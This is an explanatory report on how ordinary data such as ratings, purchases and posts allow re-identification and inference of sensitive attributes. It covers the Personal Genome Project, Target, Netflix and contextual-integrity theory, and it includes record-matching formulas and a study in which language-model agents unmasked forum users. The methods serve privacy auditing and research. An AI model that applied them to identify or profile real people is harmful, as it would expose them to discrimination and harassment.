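# Inferring identity and sensitive attributes from harmless-looking data

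## Two ways harmless-looking data reveal people, and how success is measured

Film ratings, playlists, page Likes, friend lists and casual posts record ordinary behaviour, and few people think of them as private. But an observer can use them to infer a person's identity or a sensitive attribute that the data do not state. Either inference is a leak. A sensitive attribute is a fact whose exposure can do harm, such as a person's sexual orientation, religion, illness or political opinions.

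Harmless-looking data can reveal private information in two ways. In re-identification, an observer links a record without a name to the person it describes, and so learns everything else in that record. In attribute inference, an observer uses other data about a person or their contacts to predict a fact the person hasn't disclosed, based on a pattern found among people who did disclose it.

### Re-identification: the Personal Genome Project

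A record is what a database holds about one person, usually a single row of a table. The Personal Genome Project publishes a record, or profile, for each volunteer online, with their DNA and medical history under an identification number. Volunteers can also enter their birth date, gender and postal (ZIP) code. Sweeney, Abu and Winn (2013), in *Identifying Participants in the Personal Genome Project by Name*, copied all 1,130 profiles that were public in September 2011 and found that 579 gave all three fields. American voter lists give the same three fields next to each voter's name. When exactly one voter matched a profile, the researchers assigned that voter's name to it.

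The voter list alone produced 130 names, of which nine were wrong. A public-records website produced 156, many of them for the same people. The researchers' programs also found 103 names in files that volunteers had uploaded. Many of the DNA files were compressed, and unpacking one could reveal a filename containing the volunteer's name. Together these sources put a name to 241 of the 579 profiles, or 42%, without using the DNA itself. The project's staff, who knew the volunteers' real names, scored 84% of the matches as correct, or 97% if nicknames such as "Jim" for "James" are counted as correct. Some profiles in the database mention abortions, depression or illegal drug use.

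The researchers had only about 72% of the voter registrations, and some volunteers had probably moved since filling in their profiles, so a fuller list would likely have matched more of them. Auxiliary information is anything an observer brings from outside the data set, in this case the voter list. A data holder cannot see or control it, which is the main reason that removing names gives so little assurance that people can't be identified.

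### Attribute inference: Target and the baby registry

*How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012) describes how a statistician at the American retailer Target studied women who had given their due dates when joining its baby-shower registry. He compared their purchases with those dates and found that they bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester and stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first 20 weeks. Many people buy lotion, so one purchase is weak evidence of pregnancy, but he combined about 25 products into a "pregnancy prediction" score. He applied the score to every regular female shopper in Target's national database, including those who had told Target nothing, and obtained a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

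The method is ordinary and credible, but the famous story about it, in which a father learns of his teenage daughter's pregnancy from Target's coupons, has much weaker support. Target told Duhigg that "almost all of your statements contain inaccurate information" and would not say which. Piatetsky (2014), in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?*, reported that Eric Siegel, who ran the conference where the statistician had presented the work, doubted the story because nothing in Duhigg's article links the coupons to the pregnancy score. The article also gives no error rate, and its one figure, an 87 percent chance of pregnancy, is for a shopper whom an employee made up as an illustration.

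In practice, the two routes differ in what deleting a sensitive column prevents. Deletion stops a re-identified record from exposing that column, but it does not stop anyone from predicting the same fact from the remaining columns. Target, for example, did not need a database field recording pregnancy to predict it.

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks*, define attribute inference as working out a private value from a person's public values and other related information. They complain that other researchers call the same thing "model inversion" or "property inference". Attribute inference differs from membership inference, which means working out only whether a given record was among the data used to build a model.

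### Chaining the two routes

An observer can use predicted attributes to match an account to a person. Gong and Liu (2016), in *You are Who You Know and How You Behave*, point out that an inferred employer or field of study, even if it isn't secret, may help link an account to the same person's account on another site or to a voter registration. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, treat the unmasking of online accounts as the same two steps, profiling the writer from the posts and then matching the profile to a known person. They collected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave profiles drawn from the users' posts to language-model agents with web search. The agents correctly named 226 of the 338, and nine in ten of the names they gave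 were right. The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn pages are probably easier to find than people who are hiding.

Chaining also works in the other direction. Once someone has matched an anonymous list of film ratings to a person, a model can predict that person's politics from the ratings. Matching a record to a person can therefore harm them even when the record contains no secrets.

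### From birth certificates to free text

The technique behind re-identification began as a tool for medical statistics. Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues (1959), in *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records*, wanted to follow families through official files in order to study hereditary disease. They had a computer compare 34,138 births in British Columbia with 114,471 marriages and decide which births belonged to which couples. Clerks had misspelt surnames and swapped initials, so no single field was reliable. The researchers gave each agreement between two records a weight:

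weight = log₂ (how often true pairs agree this way ÷ how often accidental pairs do)

The computer added the weights. A total of 4 means odds of 16 to 1 that the records belong together, and 10 means about 1,000 to 1. Agreement on rare values adds more weight. A pair of records gains a lot if both list the husband's birthplace as Switzerland and the wife's as New Zealand, but little if both list British Columbia for husband and wife. Combinations are rarer still. More than half of the brides' surnames recurred in the file, but nearly 80% of the *pairs* of surnames occurred only once. The method found about 98.3% of the possible links, with 0.7% spurious ones. A follow-up paper, *Record linkage*, stated the general principle that details too unreliable to use alone may distinguish people well when combined. In 1969 Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter gave the method a formal theory, with a rule for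 sorting pairs into links, non-links and doubtful cases.

Latanya Sweeney used record linkage to test privacy. In the mid-1990s, as the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School recounts, a Massachusetts agency released the hospital visits of state employees without their names. Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars and used it to find the state governor's record. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000), she then examined how widely this method would work. She used the term quasi-identifier for a set of fields that single out a person, or nearly do, only in combination. With two genders, five ZIP codes and about 36,500 possible birth dates, Cambridge had 365,000 possible combinations for 54,805 voters. If the voters were spread evenly over the combinations, about 86% of them would have one that no other voter shared.

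Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that 87% of people in the United States had a unique combination of ZIP code, gender and birth date. The share fell to 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and to 18% with county. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* put the ZIP code figure at 63% using the 2000 census, and Sweeney has since called 87% an upper bound. Even 63% overstates what an observer would achieve in practice, because the observer can identify a unique person only with a list that includes that person. The Personal Genome Project test was partly a reply to critics who said there were too few documented cases. Its figure of 42%, which came partly from file names, better indicates what a real attempt with ordinary sources would achieve.

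Databases at the time held birth dates and postcodes. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, look back on their 2008 study, which matched nameless Netflix ratings to public film reviews, and conclude that observers no longer need demographic fields. About 33 bits of information, the unit Newcombe used, are enough to single out one person among everyone alive, and a history of hundreds of films or places easily contains that much. Making a few fields coarser, the standard way to protect demographic data, does not protect such histories. Other researchers applied the work to friendships and Facebook Likes. *From Beats to Breaches* (2026) extends it to music playlists and lists emoji use and gaming data among the other sources that researchers have tried. Language models now make it possible to use free text, which earlier matching methods could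 use only after someone had converted it into structured fields.

### How a classifier adds up weak clues

A classifier is a procedure that takes what is known about a person and returns a category, or a probability for each category. Researchers build one from training data, which are records of people for whom they have both the clues and the true answer. The survey *Privacy in Social Media* (2018) describes how an observer can train a classifier on social network users with public profiles and then apply it to users whose profiles are private. Before training, researchers set aside some of the people whose true answers they know, and they score the classifier only on them. Without these held-out data the score means little, because a model with thousands of clues can fit coincidences specific to the people it was trained on.

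Logistic regression is the plainest classifier in common use. It gives the probability p that a person has the attribute as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ))

Each x is a clue, for example 1 if the person liked a certain page and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights b to best fit the probabilities to the labelled people. The sum in the inner brackets is the logarithm of the odds, so each clue that is present multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, e^b.

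Suppose a person with none of the clues has a 4% chance of having the attribute, or odds of 1 to 24, and each of three clues has a weight of 1.1, which triples the odds. One clue raises the chance to 11%, two to 27%, and three to 53%. No single clue would convince anybody. The arithmetic closely resembles Newcombe's, since evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale. This is why checking a data set one column at a time for "revealing" items misses most of the risk.

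### AUC, precision, recall and the base rate

Published claims usually report a classifier's success as one number, and the choice of number matters. A common choice is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model scores a random person with the attribute above a random person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC measures how well a model ranks people, not the chance that a particular flagged person has the attribute.

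Measuring precision and recall requires choosing a threshold and flagging everyone who scores above it. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the attribute, and recall is the share of people with the attribute who are flagged. Both measures also apply to re-identification. The voter-list match in the Personal Genome Project had a precision of 93% (121 of 130 names) and a recall of 21% (121 of 579 profiles).

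Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the population that has the attribute. If 400 of 10,000 people (4%) have it, a model that finds 80% of the 400 and wrongly flags 10% of the others will flag 320 people correctly and 960 incorrectly, a precision of 25%.

| | Have the attribute | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 960 | 1,280 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 8,640 | 8,720 |
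| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Recall is 80%, but precision is 320 out of 1,280, or 25%, so three in four flags are wrong. This happens even with a model that most researchers would consider good. Its AUC is about 0.93 if its scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups. Precision is low because the model wrongly flags a tenth of the 9,600 people without the attribute, and those 960 people outnumber all 400 true cases.

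The flag's likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. This ratio is eight, because the flag appears in 80% of people with the attribute and 10% of people without it. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 24 by eight gives odds of 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%. Anyone reading a claim about a classifier can do this calculation for the population that matters. If researchers tested the same model on a sample in which half the people had the attribute, its precision would be 89%, but that figure would be a very poor guide to its precision in the general public.

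Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, also misleads. The model in the table classifies 89.6% of people correctly, but a model that flags nobody would be right for 96%. Any accuracy figure therefore needs a comparison with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) tested what a language model can infer from the advertisements people saw. The question about people's preferred party had more than two answers, and the model was right 41.6% of the time, far above the accuracy of always guessing the most common party.

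Whether 25% precision is good enough depends on who uses the predictions. An advertiser who mails 1,280 people at random reaches about 51 who have the attribute. Mailing 1,280 people chosen by the model reaches 320, more than six times as many, and the other 960 mailings cost only postage. Harford (2014), in *Big Data*, makes this point about Target's pregnancy predictions. He says even a modest gain in accuracy is worth having, but profit doesn't show that the predictions are always right. He quotes the data analyst Kaiser Fung, who had built similar systems and spoke of a "huge false positive issue". Fung suspected that Target mixed coupons for wine glasses with those for baby clothes because it knew that many of the recipients were not pregnant.

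The 960 people wrongly flagged may suffer for something untrue if the flag concerns sexual orientation or religion and reaches an employer, a relative or the police. The 320 correctly flagged can be harmed too, because raising the probability from 4% to 25% can be enough to start an investigation or a rumour. Low precision is therefore a good reason to doubt a flag, but it does not justify releasing the data.

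An observer can also act on only the most confident inferences. In a test on 1.1 million Google+ users, Gong and Liu inferred the cities where people had lived and were right for 57% of the users. When they kept only the half of users whose inferences had the highest confidence, they were right for over 90%. A single average can hide a group of people who are very exposed, so an audit should report results at several confidence thresholds.

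### The order of an audit and its ground rules

An audit tries these attacks on a data set before someone else does. The auditor starts with matching, because an outsider who can tie a record to a name learns everything in it without having to predict anything. The auditor takes the data exactly as it would be released, lists what an outsider could plausibly know, and counts the records that this knowledge singles out. Next, the auditor makes predictions from people's own behaviour, then from their contacts, then from anything they wrote, and compares each prediction's score on held-out people with the base rate. The auditor then checks whether the predictions would hold for people unlike those in the test, applies any available protection, and repeats the attacks on the protected data. The decision to release, share or keep the data comes last.

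A careless audit can cause the harm it is meant to measure. In *Breaking Good*, the geneticist Yaniv Erlich proposed that researchers use artificial data if it can prove the point. If the test needs real people, they should choose those who have already revealed their identity or who have opted in. They should also obey the data's terms of use, publish no intimate details, and tell the data's owner what went wrong. The Personal Genome Project met the consent condition unusually well. Its volunteers pass an entrance exam and sign forms that warn of identification, and the project invited two research groups to demonstrate re-identification on its public data (Personal Genome Project, 2013). The published paper protected intimate details less well, because it cited three profile numbers as examples of sensitive conditions.

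Consent on that scale is rare, so most tests rely on labels that already exist. Lermen and colleagues hid links that users had published themselves. They also split single users' histories in two and tested whether their method could rejoin the halves, so the correct match was known without unmasking anyone. *Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads* (2026) uses synthetic users calibrated from public data, whose attributes the researchers assigned. Each of these approaches makes the test less realistic. Synthetic users behave only as their designers expect, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than a person's official and secret accounts would.

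An audit works just as well under the rule against named predictions. An auditor can check a prediction only when the true answer is known, so predictions about people who never disclosed the attribute add no evidence and create a list that someone could steal or misuse. The auditor should test predictions on people whose attribute is known, report totals and error rates, and delete the individual predictions.

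Researchers disagree about whether to publish their methods. Erlich holds that researchers are ethically obliged to share their algorithms and recipes, because otherwise the work is not research. Lermen and colleagues withheld their agent and its exact prompts to prevent misuse. The case for withholding is stronger because the agent cost one to four dollars per person and took minutes to do what could take a human investigator hours. A company auditing its own data can avoid the dilemma by giving the full method to the people who must fix the leak and publishing only the error rates.

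## Why a list of sensitive data types is not enough

Before trying any attack, many auditors label each column in a data set "sensitive" (such as health or religion) or "harmless" (such as film ratings or playlists). They then delete the sensitive columns and approve the rest. Many privacy rules, including legal lists of special categories, similarly restrict data by information type, the category that a rule assigns to data, such as "health data" or "viewing history".

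The risk of a data type depends on what other data accompany it and who sees it. Weak clues add up, a combination of columns can reveal a secret that no single column does, and what a column reveals depends on what the observer already knows. A list of sensitive types treats each type as having a fixed meaning and risk, so an auditor who uses it to rate a table by its riskiest column can underestimate the risk of the whole table.

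### Weak clues add up

Suppose again that an attribute has a base rate of 4%, or odds of 1 to 24, and that 60% of people with the attribute have rated a certain film, compared with 30% of everyone else. The rating has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds to 2 to 24, a probability of about 8%. An auditor who checks this column alone will reasonably call it harmless, since more than nine in ten people who rated the film don't have the attribute.

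Now suppose there are ten such films and the clues are independent. This means that among people with the attribute, those who rated one film are no more likely than the others to have rated the next, and that the same holds among people without it. The likelihood ratios then multiply. For a person who rated all ten films:

odds = 2¹⁰ ÷ 24 = 1,024 ÷ 24 ≈ 42.7 to 1

probability = 42.7 ÷ 43.7 ≈ 98%

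| Independent clues present | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 24 | 4% |
| 1 | 2 to 24 | 8% |
| 3 | 8 to 24 | 25% |
| 5 | 32 to 24 | 57% |
| 7 | 128 to 24 | 84% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 24 | 98% |

This calculation assumes that the clues are independent. A film, its sequel and the page of its leading actor may all attract the same fans, in which case the second and third clues add no information. If the ten clues are copies of three, the odds are only 2³ ÷ 24, or 1 to 3, and the probability is 25%. An analyst who multiplied all ten would report 98%, which is one way that claims about inference become inflated. Training a logistic regression on all ten clues together largely avoids the mistake, because the model splits the weight of a single clue among its copies.

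Few people will have rated all ten films, and the films a person hasn't rated are evidence too. Each has a likelihood ratio of 40% ÷ 70%, or about 0.57. A typical person with the attribute has rated six of the ten, which multiplies the odds by 2⁶ × 0.57⁴, or about 6.8, and gives a probability of 22%. With thirty independent films of the same kind, a typical person with the attribute has rated eighteen, and the probability is 93%. A test on a short extract of someone's history can therefore miss a risk that a test on the full history would reveal.

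### A secret that no single column holds

Columns can also be useless as clues individually but decisive together. For example, let A and B be two fair, independent coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and let S be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they match.

| A | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely. An observer who learns that A is 1 still has two possible rows, one with S = 0 and one with S = 1, so the chance that S is 1 remains one half. The same goes for B, but an observer who learns both knows S for certain.

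Mutual information, a measure of how much an observer can learn about one variable X by seeing another, Y, expresses this in bits:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) p(y)) ]

For A and S, each of the four combinations has probability 1/4, which equals the product of the separate probabilities, so every logarithm and the mutual information are zero. For the pair (A, B) and S, each of the four possible outcomes has probability 1/4, but the product of the separate probabilities is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. Every logarithm is then 1, and the mutual information is 1 bit, which is all the information in S. Deleting either column protects S completely, so neither can be singled out as the sensitive one.

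A logistic regression on A and B would miss this leak. The best weight for each column is zero, so the model would do no better than chance, even though A and B together determine S exactly. To detect the leak, the auditor has to add the product of A and B as another input or use a model that can learn interactions between columns.

Exact exclusive-or is rare in records of ordinary behaviour. Cryptographers produce it on purpose, to split a secret between two holders so that neither can read it alone. Milder cases, in which two records together reveal more than either does alone, are common. Helen Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, recalls the "database matching" of the 1980s, which could compare a list of welfare recipients with a list of federal employees. A name that appears on both lists suggests fraud, even though appearing on either one is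 unremarkable. Alarmed by the practice, the US Congress passed a law on computer matching in 1988. Nissenbaum also retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party mentions that the first person whose confession he heard was a murderer, and later another guest greets him warmly and says he was the priest's first penitent. Anyone who heard both remarks can infer that the guest is a murderer, which neither remark reveals alone.

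### What a column reveals depends on the observer

In *Situated Information Flow Theory*, Sebastian Benthall (2019) argues that data have no stable meaning, because what someone can learn from them depends on how they came about and what other information accompanies them. He therefore objects to the common picture of information as a fluid like water or oil. His theory separates two meanings of "information flow". The first is causal flow, in which one event brings about another, as when a company sends a file and a recipient gets it. The second is a regular association, in which two things occur together reliably enough that someone who sees one can learn about the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* gives the example of a tree's rings, which can show when the tree began to grow.

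Two people's information can be associated even when none passes between them. Benthall (2018), in *Context, Causality, and Information Flow*, imagines a teacher, Alice, who privately tells each student their rank in a test. Bob hears that he came second and Eve hears that she came first. Eve now knows that Bob heard he was second at best, because the same test results caused both messages. Her conclusion also depends on Alice having used class participation to break ties. If Alice had allowed ties, Eve couldn't have ruled out that Bob was also first.

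A message about one person can also reveal facts about someone else. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy*, point out that someone who says "I am an identical twin" reduces the listener's uncertainty about the sex and genetic traits of a sibling who has said nothing. How much the listener learns depends on what they already know about the speaker.

Benthall makes this exact with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point stands for an uncertain quantity and each arrow runs from a quantity to another that it directly influences, without ever forming a loop. Every quantity has a set of probabilities that depend only on the quantities pointing to it. A small network for the subject of this report might contain two chains:

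attribute → films rated → released file → observer

attribute → friend list → observer

A column stating the attribute would add a direct arrow from the attribute to the released file. Deleting that column removes the arrow but leaves both chains in place. Rating a film doesn't change a person's religion, so no arrow runs from the films to the attribute. The observer can still infer the attribute from the film ratings by using other people's data to learn how often people with and without the attribute rate each film.

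The network also shows when likelihood ratios can be multiplied. As drawn, a person's films and friends are independent once the attribute is fixed, so an observer can multiply the evidence from the two. But friends recommend films to each other, which adds an arrow from the friend list to the films. Multiplying would then count some of the same evidence twice. Nobody can tell from the columns alone whether ten clues provide as much evidence as ten independent ones or only three.

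A different kind of dependence arises when one event has two possible causes. In Benthall's example, Alice is late for work either because she missed her alarm or because of traffic, and ruling out one explanation makes the other more likely. Suppose that a support group for an illness admits only patients and their relatives, and that everyone eligible is equally likely to join. If 4% of people are patients and, independently, 4% have a relative who is a patient, an observer who sees only the membership list can give each member a 51% chance of being a patient (0.04 ÷ (1 − 0.96²)). That chance rises to 100% if the observer knows that the member has no sick relative, and falls to 4%, the rate in the general population, if the observer knows that the member has one. The list is the same in all three cases, so no single risk score for the column "group membership" could be right.

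Benthall's dissertation reproduces a known result about statistical databases. If observers may hold arbitrary auxiliary information, no designer can, in general, guarantee that the output reveals nothing new about a secret. The designer has to limit either what the system releases or which observers the guarantee covers.

Benthall draws three policy implications from the theory:

- Restrictions on transfers of data are more precise and easier to enforce than restrictions on flows of information. An inspector can establish whether a company sent a file, but not everything that the recipient could learn from it.
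- An information category needs a definition relative to a class of observers and the background knowledge they can reasonably have. For an auditor, "does this file reveal religion?" is an incomplete question until someone specifies whether the reader is a colleague, a stranger or an advertiser with years of purchase records.
- The meaning of data is ambiguous when the causal structure behind them is uncertain, and learning that structure takes aggregated data. Companies that hold such data therefore understand them better than the individuals they describe, which is one reason why these companies are hard to regulate. Target's statistician, for example, could compare many shoppers' purchases and due dates, while each shopper had only her own.

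The first two implications are in tension. Tying a category to particular observers makes it accurate because it accounts for what they can learn, but a rule about transfers is easy to enforce because it ignores this. The theory also can't provide probabilities until someone estimates the network, and real networks are much larger and less certain than these examples. An auditor can often avoid estimating the network by measuring the association directly on people whose attribute is known, but still has to decide which auxiliary information to give the simulated observer.

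### The five parameters of contextual integrity

Benthall builds partly on contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means that information flows according to the norms of its social context. The theory doesn't aim for secrecy, because medicine, education and friendship all depend on sharing personal information. A norm has five parameters, and information type is only one of them. The others are the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes, such as "with consent", "in confidence" or "with a warrant".

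Bit by Bit's *Privacy* gives an example: many people wouldn't mind if their doctor shared their health records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. Written out in full, the two flows look like this:

| Parameter | Referral | Sale |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Patient | Patient |
| Sender | Doctor | Doctor |
| Recipient | Another doctor | Marketing company |
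| Information type | Health records | Health records |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | For money |

Labelling the health records "sensitive" does not distinguish between the two flows, and labelling data that anyone can see "harmless" has the same problem. Nissenbaum notes that fellow shoppers can look into a person's shopping cart, but argues that ten people glancing at it on ten occasions are not equivalent to one company recording it every time. She also cites two large surveys she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which all five parameters affected people's judgements. A description of a practice that leaves out one of the parameters is ambiguous, and people fill the gap in different ways.

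Nissenbaum's five parameters describe how information moves, so they don't easily fit an inference made inside a single company. Target already held its customers' purchase data when it began to predict pregnancy, so it needed no new transfer of that data. Her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add a sixth parameter for how data is used, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. Her own reason is that a company can get around limits on data transfers by buying the company that holds the data.

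### The data food chain

Nissenbaum's main answer to the problem of inference is a metaphor, the data food chain. Higher-order data come from lower-order data by inference, as larger animals live on smaller ones. For example, a doctor infers a high risk of heart disease from blood pressure, cholesterol, weight and habits. The terms are relative, so the same piece of data can be both higher-order and lower-order. A purchase is higher-order than the mouse click that made it, but lower-order than the pregnancy a retailer predicts from it.

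Some higher-order data describe categories that had no name before. For example, data brokers have grouped older, less educated rural people with low net worth under the label "rural everlasting". Nissenbaum argues that such an invented category deserves the same scrutiny as heart disease, because companies use both to single people out for different treatment. A list of sensitive types could not have included "rural everlasting" before a broker invented it.

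The difficult question is which norms should govern inferred data. The prevailing commercial view is that the norms for the original data also apply to whatever is inferred from it. On this view, an insurer that lawfully buys step counts and body weights from a fitness company may handle its predictions about customers' hearts as freely as it handles the step counts. Nissenbaum says common sense supports the opposite approach, in which the norms for information about pregnancy also govern data about the toiletry and vitamin purchases that reveal it.

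Nissenbaum argues that being able to derive a piece of data doesn't settle whether someone should. If the norms allow Facebook to learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, they still apply when Facebook can work it out from the user's friends. She compares this to fertilizer bombs, which nobody would defend as legal because each ingredient is harmless on its own. The danger of the bomb can justify some control of an ingredient, and in 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security proposed that buyers of large amounts of ammonium nitrate should register. Concern about how personal data could be used has led to similar steps. The United States tightened the handling of Social Security numbers after their role in identity fraud became clear, and many people demanded limits on telephone metadata after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013.

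There is a good reason not to apply the strictest rules to all data that could hint at something sensitive. Almost any record of behaviour is a weak clue of this kind, so every column would end up on the sensitive list, and the label would no longer help anyone decide how to treat the data. The examples that persuaded governments involved a specific and serious danger from a specific ingredient. Ordinary film ratings become dangerous in bulk and in combination, which is harder to write into a rule about ratings as a type.

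Contextual integrity also struggles with the raw signals at the bottom of the data chain, such as mouse clicks, motion-sensor signals and bare GPS coordinates, which Nissenbaum calls "data primitives". People have norms about diagnoses and salaries but not about electrical pulses. Someone with light, heat and motion readings from a large building could infer where people were and how many were in a room, yet a manufacturer of lighting and temperature controls that recorded only these signals insisted to researchers that it had no privacy issues to design for. Other researchers have tried to predict an impulsive personality from smartphone motion and reaction-time data. Nissenbaum admits she once thought that judging data flows one at a time, or "atomically", would be enough to protect privacy, but she says the scale of data collection overwhelms this method. She says any scheme that labels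 medical or financial data as sensitive has the same problem.

Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025), in *What's Privacy Good for?*, go further and say that contextual integrity leaves out inferred information altogether. That overstates the gap, since Nissenbaum applies the norms for sexual orientation and pregnancy to inferences about them. Their criticism is stronger where no norm exists yet, or where a harmful practice has become normal. They would judge a use of data by the harm it does. In their survey of 400 students, respondents expected stereotyping, discrimination and manipulation when an algorithm used demographic or personality data to assess students or job candidates, but were much less inclined to regard such data as inherently private. The survey measured expectations rather than actual harm, but it suggests that a list built by asking people which data feel private would omit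 data whose use they fear.

### How a formal rule can include inference

Some of these ideas can be written in a form that a computer can check. In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006), Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, translated part of the theory into temporal logic, a language for statements about what has happened and what must happen later. A norm in this language can allow a message only if the sender, recipient and subject have certain roles, the message contains a certain attribute, and a condition on past or future actions holds. For example, a bank might be allowed to share a customer's details only if it has notified the customer.

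The model tracks which attributes of which people each participant knows at each moment. It represents inference with rules under which anyone who knows every attribute in a given set also knows a further one. A rule might derive a postcode from a full address, or an age from a date of birth. When a message arrives, the recipient gains its contents and whatever the rules derive from those contents together with earlier knowledge. Unlike the atomic view, the model can therefore account for inferences from combined data. If a recipient already has A and someone sends B, the model applies a rule that derives their exclusive-or, S, and adds S to what the recipient knows.

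However, the rules are all-or-nothing. If ten film ratings raise the probability of an attribute from 4% to 98%, there is no clear point at which the observer "knows" the attribute, so whoever uses the model must pick a threshold. Someone must also write each rule in advance, and nobody outside Target would have written one that infers pregnancy from purchases of lotion and zinc. A Bayesian network can represent the gradual rise in probability, but someone must first estimate it from data.

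A survey by Benthall, Seda Gürses and Nissenbaum, included in Benthall's dissertation, reviewed how computer scientists had applied contextual integrity. It found a lack of work using measures such as mutual information to evaluate or enforce norms. The survey notes that forbidding a system to pass on race or religion does not guarantee that nobody can infer them from the data it does pass on.

### What type labels still do well

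An employee can label data by type in an afternoon from a list of column names, without training a model or handling anyone's private information. With labels, a company can also know which rule will apply to a piece of data before collecting it. By contrast, a rule that depended on what the best available model could infer would change whenever the models improved.

Labels are also easier to enforce. Barth and colleagues could express many of the privacy notions in American laws on health records, children's data and banking, which rely heavily on roles and types. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) later presented an algorithm that checks a log of an organisation's actions against such rules. Its policy language can express every clause on transmission in the main US health privacy rule, and the algorithm works in rounds because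 logs are incomplete and grow over time. No comparable program could check a log for everything that recipients might have inferred.

Labels work best when they refer to where data came from instead of what the data are about. Benthall gives the example of "psychotherapy notes" in US health law, which are notes that a mental health professional makes about a counselling session and keeps apart from the rest of the patient's medical record. The definition excludes prescriptions and summaries of the diagnosis, even though these may reveal the same illness. A clerk can apply it by asking who wrote the notes and where they are kept. Similarly, the security standard for payment cards covers data that the card industry generates, and companies must confirm at least once a year that they have identified every place where those data are stored or sent. Neither rule prevents someone from inferring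 an illness or a bank balance from other sources, but each gives good protection to the records it names.

Nissenbaum accepts that two categories can be enough in a carefully defined setting. A hospital might reasonably put mental disorders in a stricter category than most other conditions and let fewer staff see them. This works because the hospital knows who its staff are, why they need the records and roughly what else they can look up. It doesn't know these things about the people who would see published data, so a label that worked inside the hospital is poor evidence that the same column is safe to release.

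An auditor should still begin with the list, because a column that directly records a sensitive attribute is the worst leak in the table, and removing it requires no statistics. Calling a remaining column "harmless" should mean only that it doesn't directly record such an attribute. The auditor must also test the remaining columns together.

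## Testing whether a few known ratings identify a person's record

In October 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars for a better way to predict which films its customers would like. It published 100,480,507 ratings for contestants to use, which 480,189 subscribers had given between December 1999 and December 2005. The company replaced names with numbers and kept only the ratings, from one to five stars, and their dates, so an auditor checking against a list of sensitive data types would have approved every column.

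Narayanan and Shmatikov asked how much an observer would need to know about one subscriber to find that person's record in the file, and so learn every other film the person had rated. Their test is a good model for an audit of behavioural data because they let the observer be wrong about some facts and checked whether the method could detect when the person was not in the file.

### The ratings as a sparse matrix

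The researchers treat the file as a matrix, with a row for each subscriber and a column for each film. A cell holds a rating and its date, or nothing if the subscriber never rated the film. The average subscriber rated about 209 films out of thousands, so nearly all the cells are empty.

To compare two rows, the researchers first compare them cell by cell. Two cells agree if both people rated the film and their ratings and dates fall within chosen limits, such as one star and 14 days. The similarity of two records r and r′ is then

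Sim(r, r′) = films on which the two agree ÷ films that at least one of them rated

Suppose two people each rated 100 films, with 50 in common, and agreed on 30 of those. Together they rated 150 different films, so their similarity is 30 ÷ 150, or 0.2.

Sparsity means that few records have a close neighbour. A data set is (ε, δ)-sparse if, for a record r picked at random,

Pr[Sim(r, r′) > ε for some other record r′] ≤ δ

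The Netflix file is extremely sparse. For the vast majority of subscribers, no other record had a similarity above 0.5, even when the researchers compared only which films people had rated, without the stars or dates. Obscure films are a large part of the reason. Few people have seen any particular one, but 80% of subscribers had rated at least ten films outside the 500 most popular. (The published definition of sparsity has "for all" where the proofs need "for some".)

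### Scoring every record

The observer starts with auxiliary information, here a few films that the target has rated, with approximate ratings and dates. The algorithm then gives every record in the file a score for how well it fits:

Score(r′) = Σ w(i) × [ e^(−|s − s′| ÷ 1.5) + e^(−|d − d′| ÷ 30) ]

w(i) = 1 ÷ ln(number of subscribers who rated film i)

The sum runs over the films the observer knows about. For film i, the observer believes the target gave s stars on day d, while the candidate record shows s′ stars on day d′. Each exponential equals 1 for perfect agreement and shrinks towards 0 as the gap grows. A film the candidate never rated adds nothing. The researchers found the constants, 1.5 stars and 30 days, by trial and error.

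The minus signs and absolute values in the exponents are corrections. The conference paper and its preprint, *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008), both print the exponents as plain differences, (s − s′) ÷ 1.5 and (d − d′) ÷ 30. As printed, a candidate whose date is 300 days too early would gain e^10, or about 22,000, before weighting, while a candidate with exactly the right date would gain 1. The score is meant to reward agreement, so the printed formula must be a slip, and anyone who copies it into an audit will get meaningless results.

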